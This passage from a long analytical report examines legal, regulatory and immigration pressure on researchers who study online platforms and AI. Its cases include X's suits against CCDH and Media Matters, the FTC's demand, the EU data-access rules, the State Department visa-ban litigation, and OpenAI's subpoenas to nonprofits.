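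Even a clear win for CCDH would protect future researchers less than it seems to, because X changed its terms in November 2024. The new terms charge anyone who accesses more than a million posts in a day without authorisation $15,000 per million, and send disputes to courts in Texas. A fixed charge would spare X from having to prove a loss, which was the problem in its case before Breyer. A judge might refuse to enforce the charge as a penalty, but a university lawyer advising a cautious professor would not count on that.

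### X's suits against Media Matters

Media Matters is a liberal group that monitors conservative media, and much of its work is openly partisan. In November 2023 it reported that X had placed adverts for major brands next to pro-Nazi posts. Musk promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit" as soon as the courts opened on Monday, and X sued Media Matters that day in federal court in Texas.

X alleged that Media Matters had built an unrepresentative feed and refreshed it until the pairings appeared, generating 13 to 15 times as many adverts per hour as an average user sees, according to Wccftech's *The "Thermonuclear Lawsuit" Lobbed By Elon Musk's X Against Media Matters*. The complaint did not say that the screenshots were forged. Repeated attempts of this kind are a normal way to test whether a system can fail, but they are weak evidence of how often it does. X's strongest point is that advertisers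 would have taken the report to describe something common. Media Matters calls the suit frivolous and says X is trying to bully its critics into silence.

In August 2024 Judge Reed O'Connor let X's claims against Media Matters for business disparagement and interference with contracts go ahead. A judge must assume at that stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling does not mean he believed them. Fortune (2024) reported that he also held that Texas was a proper place to sue because Media Matters had targeted companies based there, including AT&T. O'Connor reportedly owned Tesla stock. According to Law & Crime, Breyer had already cited the Texas suit in a footnote to his CCDH ruling as further evidence that X used litigation to punish critics.

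The choice of court made a large difference. Freedom of the Press Foundation points out that filing in a Texas federal court allowed Musk to avoid an anti-SLAPP motion. Texas has an anti-SLAPP law, but the federal appeals court for the region decided in 2019 that it does not apply in federal cases. X lost its California suit against CCDH in less than eight months, while its Texas suit is in its fourth year.

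Discovery has taken up much of that time. X said that Media Matters was looking for a "scoop" in Musk's private messages. Media Matters accused X of obstructing discovery to shield him, according to Law360's *X Corp. v Media Matters for America et al*. X won an order for information about the group's donors, but an appeals court put it on hold in October 2024. In April 2026 the Texas court ordered Media Matters to hand over lists of its employees and information about its editorial process (Brewer, 2026, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*). A company that alleges deliberate deception has a fair reason to ask who made the decisions, though a full staff list also covers people who had nothing to do with them. Litigation can also reach beyond the defendant, as OpenAI's subpoenas to advocacy groups showed.

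X's foreign subsidiaries also sued in Ireland and Singapore over the same report. Media Matters responded in March 2025 by suing X in California, complaining of "libel tourism", according to Michigan Public's *Media Matters sues Elon Musk's X over 'libel tourism' legal assault* (2025). It relied on X's terms of service, under which disputes were to be heard in California. Judge Vince Chhabria agreed that all the cases belonged there and barred X from continuing in Ireland. He let the Singapore case continue because both sides had already made substantive arguments in it, according to MediaPost's *Media Matters Must Face Musk Suit In Ireland, Court Rules*.

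In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit lifted the bar. The judges held that Media Matters had given up its right to invoke the clause, because it had known about the clause from the start and had litigated in Ireland for more than a year before invoking it. Their decision, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Media Matters Acted Too Late in Moving in U.S. Court* (2025), did not settle whether the clause bound X's foreign companies. Chhabria noted that the group's original lawyers seemed to have overlooked the issue, which is more likely to happen when a defendant has to fight in three countries at once.

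X sued in three countries over one report, which matches a warning sign in the EU's directive on abusive lawsuits. But the directive covers only unfounded claims, and the only court to rule on the substance of X's allegations found them sufficient for the case to proceed.

### The FTC's demand

Soon after X sued Media Matters, the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri opened investigations of the group. Federal courts in Washington blocked both investigations as probable retaliation for protected speech, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*. In May 2025 the FTC sent Media Matters a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena.

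The FTC told the courts that it was investigating possible collusion in the advertising industry, not retaliating, according to Law360's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission et al*. The theory has some basis, because competitors who agree to withhold their business can break antitrust law, and a group that urged advertisers to leave X might hold emails that prove such an agreement. X had made the same argument in a separate suit against advertisers. It dropped its claims against their trade body in July 2026, according to Law360's *X, Ad Group End Fight Over Alleged Ad Boycott Scheme*, and after losing against the brands it is now asking an appeals court to revive the case.

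The FTC asked Media Matters for much more than emails with advertisers. According to the D.C. Circuit (2025) order, the request covered all of the group's analyses of advertising on social media, the data and code needed to replicate them, its budgets, and its communications with anyone about requests to label content as hate speech or misinformation. A critic could reasonably ask for the replication data, but a group's budgets have little to do with whether advertisers conspired.

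Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the FTC's demand in August 2025 and found that "retaliatory animus" had probably motivated it, according to Techdirt's *Federal Judge Delivers Judicial Smackdown To FTC's Politically Motivated Attack* (2025). Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a conservative legal group, observed that courts almost never stop an agency before it has tried to enforce a demand. In October the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend her order while the FTC appealed.

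The FTC settled in May 2026, shortly after a hostile hearing in the appeals court. According to Media Matters (2026), which called the result "complete and total victory", the FTC withdrew its demand and promised never to send the group a substantially similar one. The terms justify most of that claim, but the settlement leaves other targets without a final appeals court ruling to rely on. One of them is NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites and challenged a separate FTC demand in January.

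### Fees and layoffs

Media Matters spent about $15 million on lawyers over 20 months, according to a New York Times investigation summarised by The Advocate. That is an average of about $750,000 a month. Fox News, summarising the same investigation, gave the period as "the last several months", which would make the rate much higher.

Media Matters laid off about a dozen people in May 2024. Its president, Angelo Carusone, blamed a "legal assault on multiple fronts" and a rapidly changing media landscape, according to TheWrap. More cuts came two years later. Darcy (2026), in *Media Matters' Musk Mayhem*, reports that Carusone warned staff of a possible shortfall in the spring, asked people who already expected to leave to say so, and made his final choices in May. The FTC gave up that month, but this came too late to save the jobs and did not end the Texas suit.

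A bill of this size is enough by itself to explain layoffs at an organisation like Media Matters, though other pressures on the budget are plausible, since the group had lost major donors and left-leaning nonprofits sometimes lose funding after an election defeat. The effect on its output is harder to establish. Fox News repeated the Times' finding that the group had scaled back its criticism of Musk and the FTC, but Media Matters had a motive to tell a court that it felt chilled, since it needed to show harm to win its injunction. One check would be to count its articles about X before and after November 2023.

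No comparable figure exists for researchers who changed their plans after watching these cases. They can learn from the cases how much it costs to defend a report about X, even if X never writes to them.

### The end of free data

For years, researchers were protected from disputes over scraping mainly because they didn't need to scrape. Twitter gave approved academics up to 10 million posts a month for free through its API. *RIP Twitter API* (Murtfeldt et al., 2024) counted 27,453 studies that had used Twitter data since 2006, in fields including public health, emergency management and disinformation.

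Twitter announced in February 2023 that it would end free access to its data. Access for large-scale work then cost about $42,000 a month, which is more per year than many research grants are worth. The cheap option allowed 10,000 posts a month, a thousandth of the earlier academic allowance. Botometer, an Indiana University tool that estimated whether an account was automated, has since had to rely on data from before the change. Researchers in CITR's 2023 survey gave the loss of data access as their main reason for cancelling or pausing projects on X.

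Meta closed CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024. The tool let researchers and journalists search public Facebook and Instagram posts and see which were spreading fastest. Mozilla and many researchers had asked the company to keep it open until after that year's US election, less than three months away. The replacement, the Meta Content Library, is in some ways better, because it shows how many times a post was viewed. But users have to apply through an outside body and do much of their analysis inside a controlled system, and most news organisations don't qualify.

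None of this looks much like what happened to the Ad Observatory. To separate retaliation from ordinary business decisions, it helps to ask whether the company closed off data access for everyone or only for a critic, how soon the closure followed an unwelcome finding, and whether the company refused an exception it could easily have made.

On this test, Twitter's closure of data access was mainly commercial. It affected hobbyists and businesses as well as academics, the company was heavily in debt, and Reddit began charging for its data the same year, when AI companies wanted huge amounts of text for training. Musk also blamed abuse by bots and scammers. But the company could have kept its working scheme for vetted academics, which counts against it. When X sued CCDH a few months later, researchers had reason to see the two decisions as connected, whatever the motive for the first.

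The case of CrowdTangle is more mixed. Meta closed the tool to everyone, not only its critics, and replaced it with the Meta Content Library. But the New York Times had reported in 2021 that Facebook executives were annoyed by journalists who used CrowdTangle to show how well right-wing commentators did on the site, and that the company had broken up the team behind it. Executives argued that the tool gave a distorted picture because it measured reactions to posts, not how many people saw them. That complaint was correct, and the new library addresses it.

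Privacy is a strong reason to limit access to data from private messages or small groups, but a weak one for a senator's public posts. A company that cites privacy while selling the same posts to anyone who can pay is limiting access for commercial reasons.

### The European right to data

The European Union has tried to make researchers' access to data less dependent on a company's goodwill. Its Digital Services Act gives academic and nonprofit researchers a right to public data from online services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. "Vetted" researchers can also request non-public data, such as records of how a recommendation system behaves.

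In both cases the research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which include threats to fundamental rights and negative effects on elections and public debate. American critics of the law, including senior officials in the Trump administration, consider it a tool of censorship. They can reasonably object that a government that defines the risks also influences what researchers can get data to study. But platforms must provide the same data whatever a researcher concludes, and someone who thinks companies remove too much conservative speech could apply to study that.

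On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the law. Part of the fine was for X's paid blue checkmarks, which the Commission considered deceptive, and its poor archive of adverts. The other €40 million was for obstructing researchers. The Commission objected that X's terms prohibit eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, including by scraping, and that its application process puts up unnecessary barriers. X's contract claim against CCDH in San Francisco also relied on a scraping ban, a kind of clause the Commission found to be an infringement, at least when applied to researchers eligible under European law. X has challenged the decision in the EU's General Court.

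In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had also broken the rules on researchers' access to public data. It said their burdensome procedures and tools often left researchers with partial or unreliable results. This suggests the problem extends beyond X and its owner's hostility to his critics.

The route for vetted researchers opened only on 29 October 2025. An applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose funding, show that the data will be secure and promise to publish the results free of charge. A national regulator judges the application. For most large American platforms that is Ireland's media commission, because their European headquarters are there. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes on the grounds that it does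 not have the data or that disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets.

Vetting takes several months and negotiation adds more, so even the quickest applicants could not expect data before well into 2026. It is unclear how many have received any. The number of approvals is a poor guide, because an approved request can still produce a late or unusable dataset. Applicants who give up do not appear in court files either.

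Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin nonprofit, sued X for access to public data so it could study discussion on the platform before the German election of 23 February 2025. On 6 February, a Berlin court ordered X to provide access. X challenged the German courts' jurisdiction, and the dispute continued for months after the election. A right to election data is much less useful after the vote, so for this kind of research the speed of enforcement matters about as much as the right.

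## Sworn testimony: visa bans and deportation threats

X's European fine also had consequences in the United States. On 23 December 2025, eighteen days after the European Commission announced the fine, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa bans on five people who had worked on online abuse, disinformation or European platform law. Two of them led member organisations of CITR, which sued in March 2026. The suit made public internal government memos and sworn statements from researchers about how the threat of deportation had affected their work.

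### How the policy came to cover researchers

US immigration law lets the Secretary of State keep out a noncitizen whose entry he reasonably believes could have serious adverse consequences for foreign policy. A parallel provision makes noncitizens already in the country deportable on similar grounds. To protect speech, Congress barred the Secretary from using either power because of beliefs, statements or associations that would be lawful in the United States, unless he personally determines that the person's presence would compromise a "compelling" foreign policy interest. He must then tell four congressional committees who the person is and why he made that determination. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) cites a House conference report that said officials should use the power "sparingly". The report gave the former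 Shah of Iran as an example of a proper case, because his entry had put Americans abroad in danger.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), written by Chief Judge James Boasberg, describes how Rubio used these powers. An internal memo approved on 23 May 2025 let the State Department restrict visas for foreigners "responsible for, or complicit in" the censorship of protected expression in the United States, and for their immediate families. Its examples included threatening people with arrest for what they do on American platforms, fining the platforms, detaining their employees and demanding users' private data.

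The government released the memo only during the suit. Carrie DeCell, one of CITR's lawyers, said it underscored the "unbounded scope" of the policy, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Says State Department Memo Confirms Unbounded Scope*. Her description is hard to reconcile with the memo's examples, nearly all of which are actions only a government can take. The department's first use of the policy also fits a narrow reading. In July 2025 Rubio revoked the visas of Alexandre de Moraes, a Brazilian Supreme Court justice who had ordered X to shut down in Brazil, and of several of his colleagues and their relatives.

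The policy became much broader in December. On 2 December the department sent its consulates a cable about H-1B visas, which technology companies often use to hire skilled foreign workers. The government has acknowledged the cable, which the press reported, but has never published it. Consular officers were to search applicants' résumés, LinkedIn profiles and media appearances for work in fact-checking, content moderation, compliance, trust and safety, or "combatting misinformation". If they found any, they were to pursue a finding that the applicant was ineligible. These categories include work that few critics of content moderation object to. Compliance staff at a platform, for example, may mainly report child sexual abuse material to the authorities, as the law requires. A department spokesperson defended the cable by noting that social media companies had once locked President Trump's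 accounts, and said Trump did not want other Americans to suffer the same way.

The European Commission fined X three days later. Rubio called the fine an attack on "all American tech platforms and the American people". On 16 December Sarah Rogers, an under secretary of state, sent him a memo of possible responses. She recommended that he find two green card holders deportable. On 19 December he did so for Imran Ahmed, who lives in the United States and runs CCDH, the nonprofit X had sued.

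Ahmed was also one of the five people Rubio named on 23 December. Rogers explained the choices in a series of posts on X. She cited Ahmed's support for the EU's Digital Services Act and a CCDH report that traced almost two thirds of anti-vaccine content on social media to twelve people, including Robert F. Kennedy Jr., now the health secretary. Rubio also named Clare Melford, a co-founder of the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rated news sites by their risk of carrying disinformation, and Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg, who run HateAid, a German nonprofit that helps people facing online abuse. Rogers cited a television interview with Ballon and a HateAid petition for researchers' access to platform data. The fifth was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner. In 2024, shortly before Elon Musk interviewed Trump live on X, Breton wrote to remind Musk of the platform's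 duties under European law.

Melford and Ballon learned of the bans from automated-looking emails about their permission to travel without a visa. Its status went from "approved" to "pending", and then it was refused. Ahmed and von Hodenberg got no direct notice. Rubio warned that the department was ready to expand the list if others did not "reverse course".

### What the witnesses swore to

CITR filed eight declarations with its request to halt the policy, according to the docket of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. They included statements by DeCell, Melford, CITR's director Brandi Geurkink, and two American professors. Two noncitizens living in the United States also gave declarations. One was Emma Briant, a British visiting professor at Notre Dame, and the other was identified only as "Member A".

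Geurkink's declaration is the broadest. CITR normally holds one or two events a month and a yearly summit. Some noncitizen members living in the United States skipped the September 2025 summit in Berlin because they feared being refused reentry. CITR stopped holding events in the United States because members abroad were afraid to travel there. At the events that still took place after December, many members would not sign in or keep a shared record of their work. Several asked CITR to remove their names from its website and stopped coming to meetings. Noncitizen members declined to be named in CITR's report on the state of the field, and CITR could not find members willing to speak publicly about their work or the policy.

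Because of the policy, CITR planned two summits for 2026, one in the United States and one abroad, so that nobody would have to cross a border. Geurkink put the extra cost at tens of thousands of dollars, which would otherwise have gone towards staff. CITR also shelved workshops on getting data from platforms and did not have time for public education about cuts to research funding.

Most of this testimony is easy to check, because cancelled events and second venues leave records. But it mainly concerns how an organisation runs. A researcher who misses a summit loses contacts and ideas but may still finish the study.

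The evidence about research itself is weaker. Boasberg wrote that some members had narrowed their research, but he cited the complaint, which is not sworn. The declarations he cited mostly concern travel, events and public speech. Member A avoided international travel and worked with CITR only behind the scenes. Briant censored herself in both writing and speaking, and considered the risk of detention even when weighing invitations within the United States.

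The complaint contains more about changes of research subject. It describes seven members, including Member A, all of whom CITR's lawyers kept anonymous to protect them.

| Member | Work | Change described in the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| A | Research director | Moved from content moderation to subjects that seemed more neutral; stopped writing opinion articles |
| B | Data scientist | Reframed work on tools for detecting coordinated fake activity, to avoid a focus on misinformation |
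| C | Head of a nonprofit | Did less work on online harms and on the United States; spoke in public less often |
| D | Professor | Moved to more neutral subjects; held no public events for a new book on disinformation |
| E | Professor | Weighed every word and made plans for a life abroad |
| F | Adjunct professor | Moved to more neutral subjects; left the country after designing a course on online harms to children |
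| G | Doctoral student | Described the same research in more neutral terms in public |

Five of the seven dropped or narrowed their subject, while E and G kept theirs but discussed it more cautiously. CITR has 30 to 40 noncitizen members in the United States, so if these accounts are accurate, at least about one in eight changed what they studied. The lawyers had good reason to choose the most affected members, but some of the people they interviewed were too frightened to appear in the complaint even anonymously, so the worst cases may be missing. The seven accounts can support a minimum for CITR's members, but they cannot show how common such changes are among noncitizen researchers in general.

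Some citizens who filed declarations changed their work too. Rebekah Tromble, a co-founder of CITR who teaches at Northeastern University, gave up much of her research on the targeted subjects because she feared it would expose her noncitizen students. She also turned down at least half a dozen invitations to speak. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University turned away a scholar who had outside funding and wanted to join his lab to study youth mental health, AI and social media. Their caution resembles that of the professors Doerfler interviewed, who feared more for other people than for themselves. Tromble has decided not to assign noncitizens to any projects she continues on these subjects. This makes her students safer, but they lose training and publications because of their immigration status.

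Melford had to cancel a trip planned for January 2026, on which she would have met American colleagues and funders and spoken to a university class. An earlier trip had been critical to winning a multi-year grant. Soon after Rubio's announcement, one funder asked GDI to remove the funder's logo from its website. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Technology Researchers Ask Court to Block Trump Policy Threatening Deportation* (2026), Melford said such disruption "slows research" and "breaks down partnerships". Her account has the clearest cause of any in the case, because the government itself stopped her from travelling and, apart from the funder's request, none of the harm depended on anyone's fear.

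### Other causes of the fear

The timing weakens some of this evidence. CITR stopped holding US events in the summer of 2025, and members skipped the Berlin summit that September. By then the government had announced that the policy would apply to people "complicit in censoring Americans", but the only targets it had announced were Brazilian judges and their families, not researchers.

Members had other reasons to fear the border. The complaint describes separate cases in which masked agents arrested noncitizens over their political speech and the government held them more than a thousand miles away. CITR argues that those arrests made the fear of this policy worse. The arrests could also have kept some people from flying to Berlin even without the policy.

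Boasberg's reasoning supports some of this doubt. The government argued that CITR could not be facing urgent harm because it had waited more than nine months after the May announcement to sue. He replied that the threat only "began to look operational" in December. That explains the delay well, but it makes the September absences weaker evidence of the policy's effects. The members who stopped signing in after December are better evidence.

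The testimony also leaves out platform employees on H-1B visas, the people the cable describes most directly. None of them gave a declaration, and CITR's members work outside technology companies. The Integrity Institute, an association of people who work on platform safety, filed a brief in support of CITR, as did the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Poynter Institute, a journalism school. All three briefs present the case as being about far more than immigration restrictions, according to *Amicus Briefs Say Trump Immigration Policy Chills Researchers’ Speech* (Bhatti and Muchhal, 2026). However, the briefs make legal arguments and are not sworn. It is not known how many trust and safety workers gave up on a visa or left the field to get one.

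### Subjective and objective chill

The government argued, among other defences, that the members' withdrawal did not establish standing to sue, an issue also disputed in *Murthy*. The law distinguishes a subjective chill, where the only injury is the person's own fear, however sincere, from an objective chill, where there is a real threat behind the fear, such as a penalty that officials have already imposed on someone in the same position.

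The leading modern case is *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the US government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. They thought their contacts were likely targets, so some flew overseas to talk in person instead of using the phone or email. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that they could not sue, because they had no proof that the government had intercepted their conversations or was about to, and a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". The cost of the flights did not give them standing either, because people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that may never come.

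Government lawyers said CITR was in the same position as the *Clapper* plaintiffs, since its members had chosen to stay at home and CITR had chosen to pay for two summits. Boasberg disagreed because Rubio had already acted against the leaders of two member organisations. The *Clapper* plaintiffs had to guess whether a secret programme reached them, whereas the State Department had published its targets' names and its reasons for choosing them.

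Boasberg also held that CITR's spending could support its standing to sue. An organisation cannot sue merely because it spent money opposing a policy it dislikes, but he found that CITR had spent money to keep its ordinary work going. This distinction matters less than Boasberg suggests, because the plaintiffs in *Clapper* who flew abroad were also trying to keep their ordinary work going, and they still lost. The important difference between the cases is how believable the threat was.

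That depends on how closely the members resemble the people Rubio named. Ahmed and Melford lead organisations that were already prominent targets of conservative criticism, and a doctoral student who studies feed design is less likely to attract an under secretary's attention. The cable partly undercuts this objection because it selected people by type of work, not prominence. But it concerned visa applicants, so it matters more to Member D, who holds H-1B status, than to Member A, a permanent resident. For permanent residents, the main evidence of danger is what happened to Ahmed. One case may well deter a careful person when the penalty is deportation, even if the odds are low.

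Boasberg found that CITR itself had standing, so he did not have to decide how strong the threat was to any particular member. He left open whether members would have had standing on their own.

The government also argued that there was no single policy, only a narrow rule about visas and a separate, individual decision about Ahmed. Boasberg pointed out that excluding someone for lawful speech also requires the Secretary's personal determination, so deportations cannot be distinguished from visa bans on the ground that they are decided individually. Officials' own statements also weakened the government's argument. Rubio had based the Ahmed decision on "the same foreign policy objectives" as the May announcement, and Rogers told Congress that Ahmed was a target of the sanctions policy. The government's lawyer conceded that the objectives were the same but said the decision was "not based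 on the policy itself". Boasberg called this a distinction without a difference.

### Advocacy or foreign censorship

The government also has a serious argument on the merits. Foreign officials do press American companies to remove speech that is lawful in the United States, and denying visas is a normal way for a government to respond. Courts usually defer to the executive on who may enter the country. Some of the five were also closely connected to European regulation. Breton wrote to Musk while in office. HateAid is a "trusted flagger" under the Digital Services Act, an official status for groups that report illegal content to platforms, and Ballon sits on a council that advises the German regulator. Someone who regards the Act as a censorship law could reasonably see HateAid as part of how it works.

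Boasberg accepted that the government may act against foreign officials who use state power to suppress speech in America, and he treated Breton as a closer case than the other four. But he objected that the policy had gone far beyond such people. At the May hearing, the government's lawyer said that someone with no tie to a foreign government who advocates content moderation "has nothing to fear from this policy". When asked how that fitted the five people Rubio had named, the lawyer said he did not have the full records and that it would not be fair to judge the policy by them.

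The court therefore never heard a detailed case that HateAid's official status made it part of a foreign government's censorship. A better-prepared defence might do more to justify some of the individual bans, but it would do less to justify the cable, which reportedly told officers to look for types of work whether or not a foreign government was involved. The *Washington Post* also reported that the State Department had looked for evidence that EU countries were overstepping the Act to censor online content, and had found none.

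Boasberg concluded that the policy probably violates the First Amendment because it penalises noncitizens on one side of a public debate, while those who want less content moderation face no comparable threat. He thought it would probably fail even under the lenient standard the government proposed.

### The stay and the orders that followed

On 14 July 2026 Boasberg stayed the policy, suspending it until the case ends. Because a stay applies to the policy itself, it protects everyone the policy would have covered, not only CITR's members. The government had asked him to limit relief to those members, citing a 2025 Supreme Court decision against nationwide injunctions. But three weeks before he issued the stay, the federal appeals court in Washington had held that a stay is a different remedy from an injunction.

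According to the immigration law firm Fragomen, the State Department is barred for now from denying or revoking a visa because of someone's work on misinformation, fact-checking, content moderation, compliance or trust and safety. The department can still refuse a visa on other grounds. Boasberg declined to rule on any individual visa denial or deportation decision, including those against the five.

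In the ruling that suspended the policy, Boasberg refused CITR's request for an order forbidding the government to retaliate against people who took part in the suit, or to use information from it for immigration enforcement. He understood the concern but found the remaining risk hypothetical once the policy was suspended, and told CITR it could come back if a concrete threat appeared. A noncitizen deciding whether to testify later in the case can rely only on that option to return to court. Nicole Schneidman of Protect Democracy, which represents CITR alongside the Knight Institute, was therefore too optimistic when she said researchers could now continue "without the fear of retaliatory visa denials or deportations" (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Federal Court Suspends Trump Immigration Policy Targeting Technology Researchers*, 2026).

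The two sides then argued for months about what the stay covered. CITR asked Boasberg to clarify it in August, and the government opposed the request. He granted it in part on 1 October and asked for more briefs. On 4 November he ruled for CITR that the stay also covers "paragraph 8", according to the docket of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, though the entry doesn't identify the document that contains the paragraph. The docket showed no appeal by that date. In the nearly four months between the stay and that ruling, a cautious university lawyer could hardly have told a noncitizen researcher exactly which government actions the stay prevented.

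The stay is also preliminary. Boasberg decided only that CITR was likely to win, based on written statements and lawyers' arguments, and nobody has cross-examined the witnesses at a trial. In May, the government asked him to dismiss the suit for lack of injury, according to Law360's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio et al* (2026). His finding on standing makes that request hard to grant, but a higher court could disagree.

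The suspension also allows a test of the testimony. Geurkink swore that members would return to CITR's reports and events if the policy were lifted, and Member A said they would be much more likely to associate publicly with CITR again. If members sign the next report and CITR resumes its American events, that would be good evidence that the policy had kept them away. If members stay away, the reason will be less clear, because they may distrust a temporary order or fear other immigration enforcement.

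Ahmed filed his own suit in New York on 24 December 2025, the day after Rubio's announcement, and the next day a federal judge barred the government from arresting or detaining him. In February the court approved an agreement that keeps the order in place while the litigation continues, and the order was still in force when CITR sued in March. Ahmed's suit challenges Rubio's decision directly, so it could settle whether the government may deport a permanent resident for this kind of work.

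## First-hand accounts and documents: pressure on AI risk researchers

Rubio chose all five of his targets for their work on social media or the laws that govern it. The best-documented pressure on people who study or campaign on AI risk came from OpenAI during its litigation with Elon Musk. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it.

The evidence is thinner here than in CITR's case. There are only a few episodes, and most information about them comes from posts and interviews by the people involved, who do not risk prosecution if they exaggerate. The main exception is the text of two of the subpoenas, which an OpenAI executive published, so outsiders can compare both sides' accounts with what the company demanded.

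### What OpenAI asked for

Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit, left in 2018 and sued it in 2024 over its plan to become a for-profit company. OpenAI countersued in April 2025, accusing him of harassing it. Sophia (2025) reported in *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court* that a judge let those claims go ahead that August. OpenAI could therefore legitimately look for evidence that Musk was behind other people's attacks on it.

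Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, identified the recipients. One was Encode, which worked on California's SB 53, a bill that set transparency rules and whistleblower protections for large AI companies. Another was The Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee, which had published a 50-page report on OpenAI's history and organised an open letter with more than 10,000 signatures. The others were the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from AI; Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST); the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI); the campaign group Ekō; and the San Francisco Foundation, a local grant-maker.

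Not all of these are AI risk groups. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, pointed out that four of them had joined public campaigns against the company's restructuring, one of which he had worked on. The Encode subpoena shows that OpenAI's interest went well beyond Musk. thezvi reproduces the subpoena's nine requests, which the table groups by subject.

| What OpenAI wanted from Encode | Connection to the Musk case |
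|---|---|
| Documents on any role Musk had in founding Encode, in funding it, or in an open letter to OpenAI | Direct |
| Contacts or coordination with Musk, the Future of Life Institute, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Direct for Musk, looser for the others |
| Documents on bids to buy OpenAI | Direct, since Musk had led a bid in February 2025 |
| Every funder, with amounts and dates | Only if Musk or an ally was among them |
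| All documents on OpenAI's governance and structure | The subject of the lawsuit, but OpenAI has its own records |
| All documents on SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI | None apparent |

Six of the nine requests concerned Musk, his suspected allies or the bid, while the other three were not limited to those subjects. LASST reportedly received similar demands about two other California bills, one of which might have blocked OpenAI's restructuring.

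### The recipients' accounts

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, was sitting down to dinner with his wife in early August 2025 when a sheriff's deputy came to the door. One subpoena was addressed to Encode and another to him personally, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). Calvin says OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. The published subpoena text does not list those groups, but a demand for every document about SB 53 would have covered messages with them. Because the bill protected whistleblowers, some people who discussed it with Encode may well have worked at OpenAI.

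He called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. Lawyers represented Encode for free, which he thinks saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. He said nothing publicly about the demand for his messages until the governor had signed SB 53, more to avoid distracting from the bill than out of fear. As a result, legislators debated the bill without knowing about the demand.

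Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, was travelling when a process server came to his home in Oklahoma on 19 August. He received two 15-page subpoenas by email. He said at the time that OpenAI was asking for, "practically speaking", a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation, former employee and member of the public the group had talked to about the restructuring. Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands* summarises a later interview in which Johnston left out "practically speaking" and said the company was asking for every former employee the group had spoken to.

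The subpoena, as thezvi describes it, asked for all funding sources and for all documents on OpenAI's governance, structure and investors. The list of contacts resulted from the breadth of the request, so Johnston's first version is the accurate one. The difference hardly matters for his sources, because the Midas Project's report relied on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees, and full compliance would have disclosed those conversations to the company.

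The most lasting harm Johnston described was that he could not buy legal insurance after the subpoena. Every insurer he approached refused, and at least one said it was worried about the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Landymore attributes the refusals to news coverage. If that is right, a small group may have to choose between staying insurable and seeking publicity, one of its few defences against a powerful company. Without insurance, Johnston's group would have to cover the next legal demand from its own budget, which was under $75,000 in the year before the subpoena.

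None of the seven groups has said publicly that it gave up a project because of the subpoenas. The Future of Life Institute said it remained focused on its mission. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation called her group's subpoena a "fishing expedition", but she also thought the affair was distracting people from the restructuring. The subpoenas may also do less visible damage, because former employees who learn that a company has demanded a watchdog's files may decide not to talk to the watchdog. Nobody has measured this effect, and people who stay silent for that reason have no motive to say so.

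### OpenAI's defence

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas a routine part of litigation. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and Kwon thought it was odd for a safety group to side with Musk, so the company was entitled to ask who was funding it. He said lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate a narrower set. He added that deputies often work part-time as process servers and that he had been told someone phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the company wanted to know whether the groups' backers held stakes in its competitors worth billions of dollars, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

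Some of this is reasonable. American nonprofits generally do not have to publish their donors' names, and a company facing a coordinated campaign may fairly wonder who is funding it. Encode had also received money from the Future of Life Institute, which Musk advises, according to an article reposted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. That link would justify a question about that particular money, though an adviser does not control an institute's grants.

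OpenAI's other grounds for suspicion were weaker. It suspected CANI of ties to Musk because the group's chair lived in a house belonging to a company called Tesla Place. The owners, an elderly couple, said they had named the company after the street's former name. Kwon also listed the Midas Project among groups that were "suddenly newly formed". Johnston replied that it was 19 months old, so it was founded around March 2024, within weeks of Musk's first suit against OpenAI. Kwon was roughly right about the timing, but new groups tend to form when a subject is in the news, so the date is poor evidence that Musk funded this one.

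Encode was not a party to the lawsuit but had filed a friend-of-the-court brief, in which an outsider offers the judge an argument. Page replied to Kwon that it is highly unusual to subpoena a nonprofit for filing one. Delaware's attorney general had also filed one. LASST, the Midas Project and Ekō had filed no brief, but Kwon said they were subpoenaed because they had also seemed to oppose the restructuring and could in theory have had Musk's backing. By that reasoning, almost any critic of the restructuring could expect a subpoena, including people who opposed it for their own reasons.

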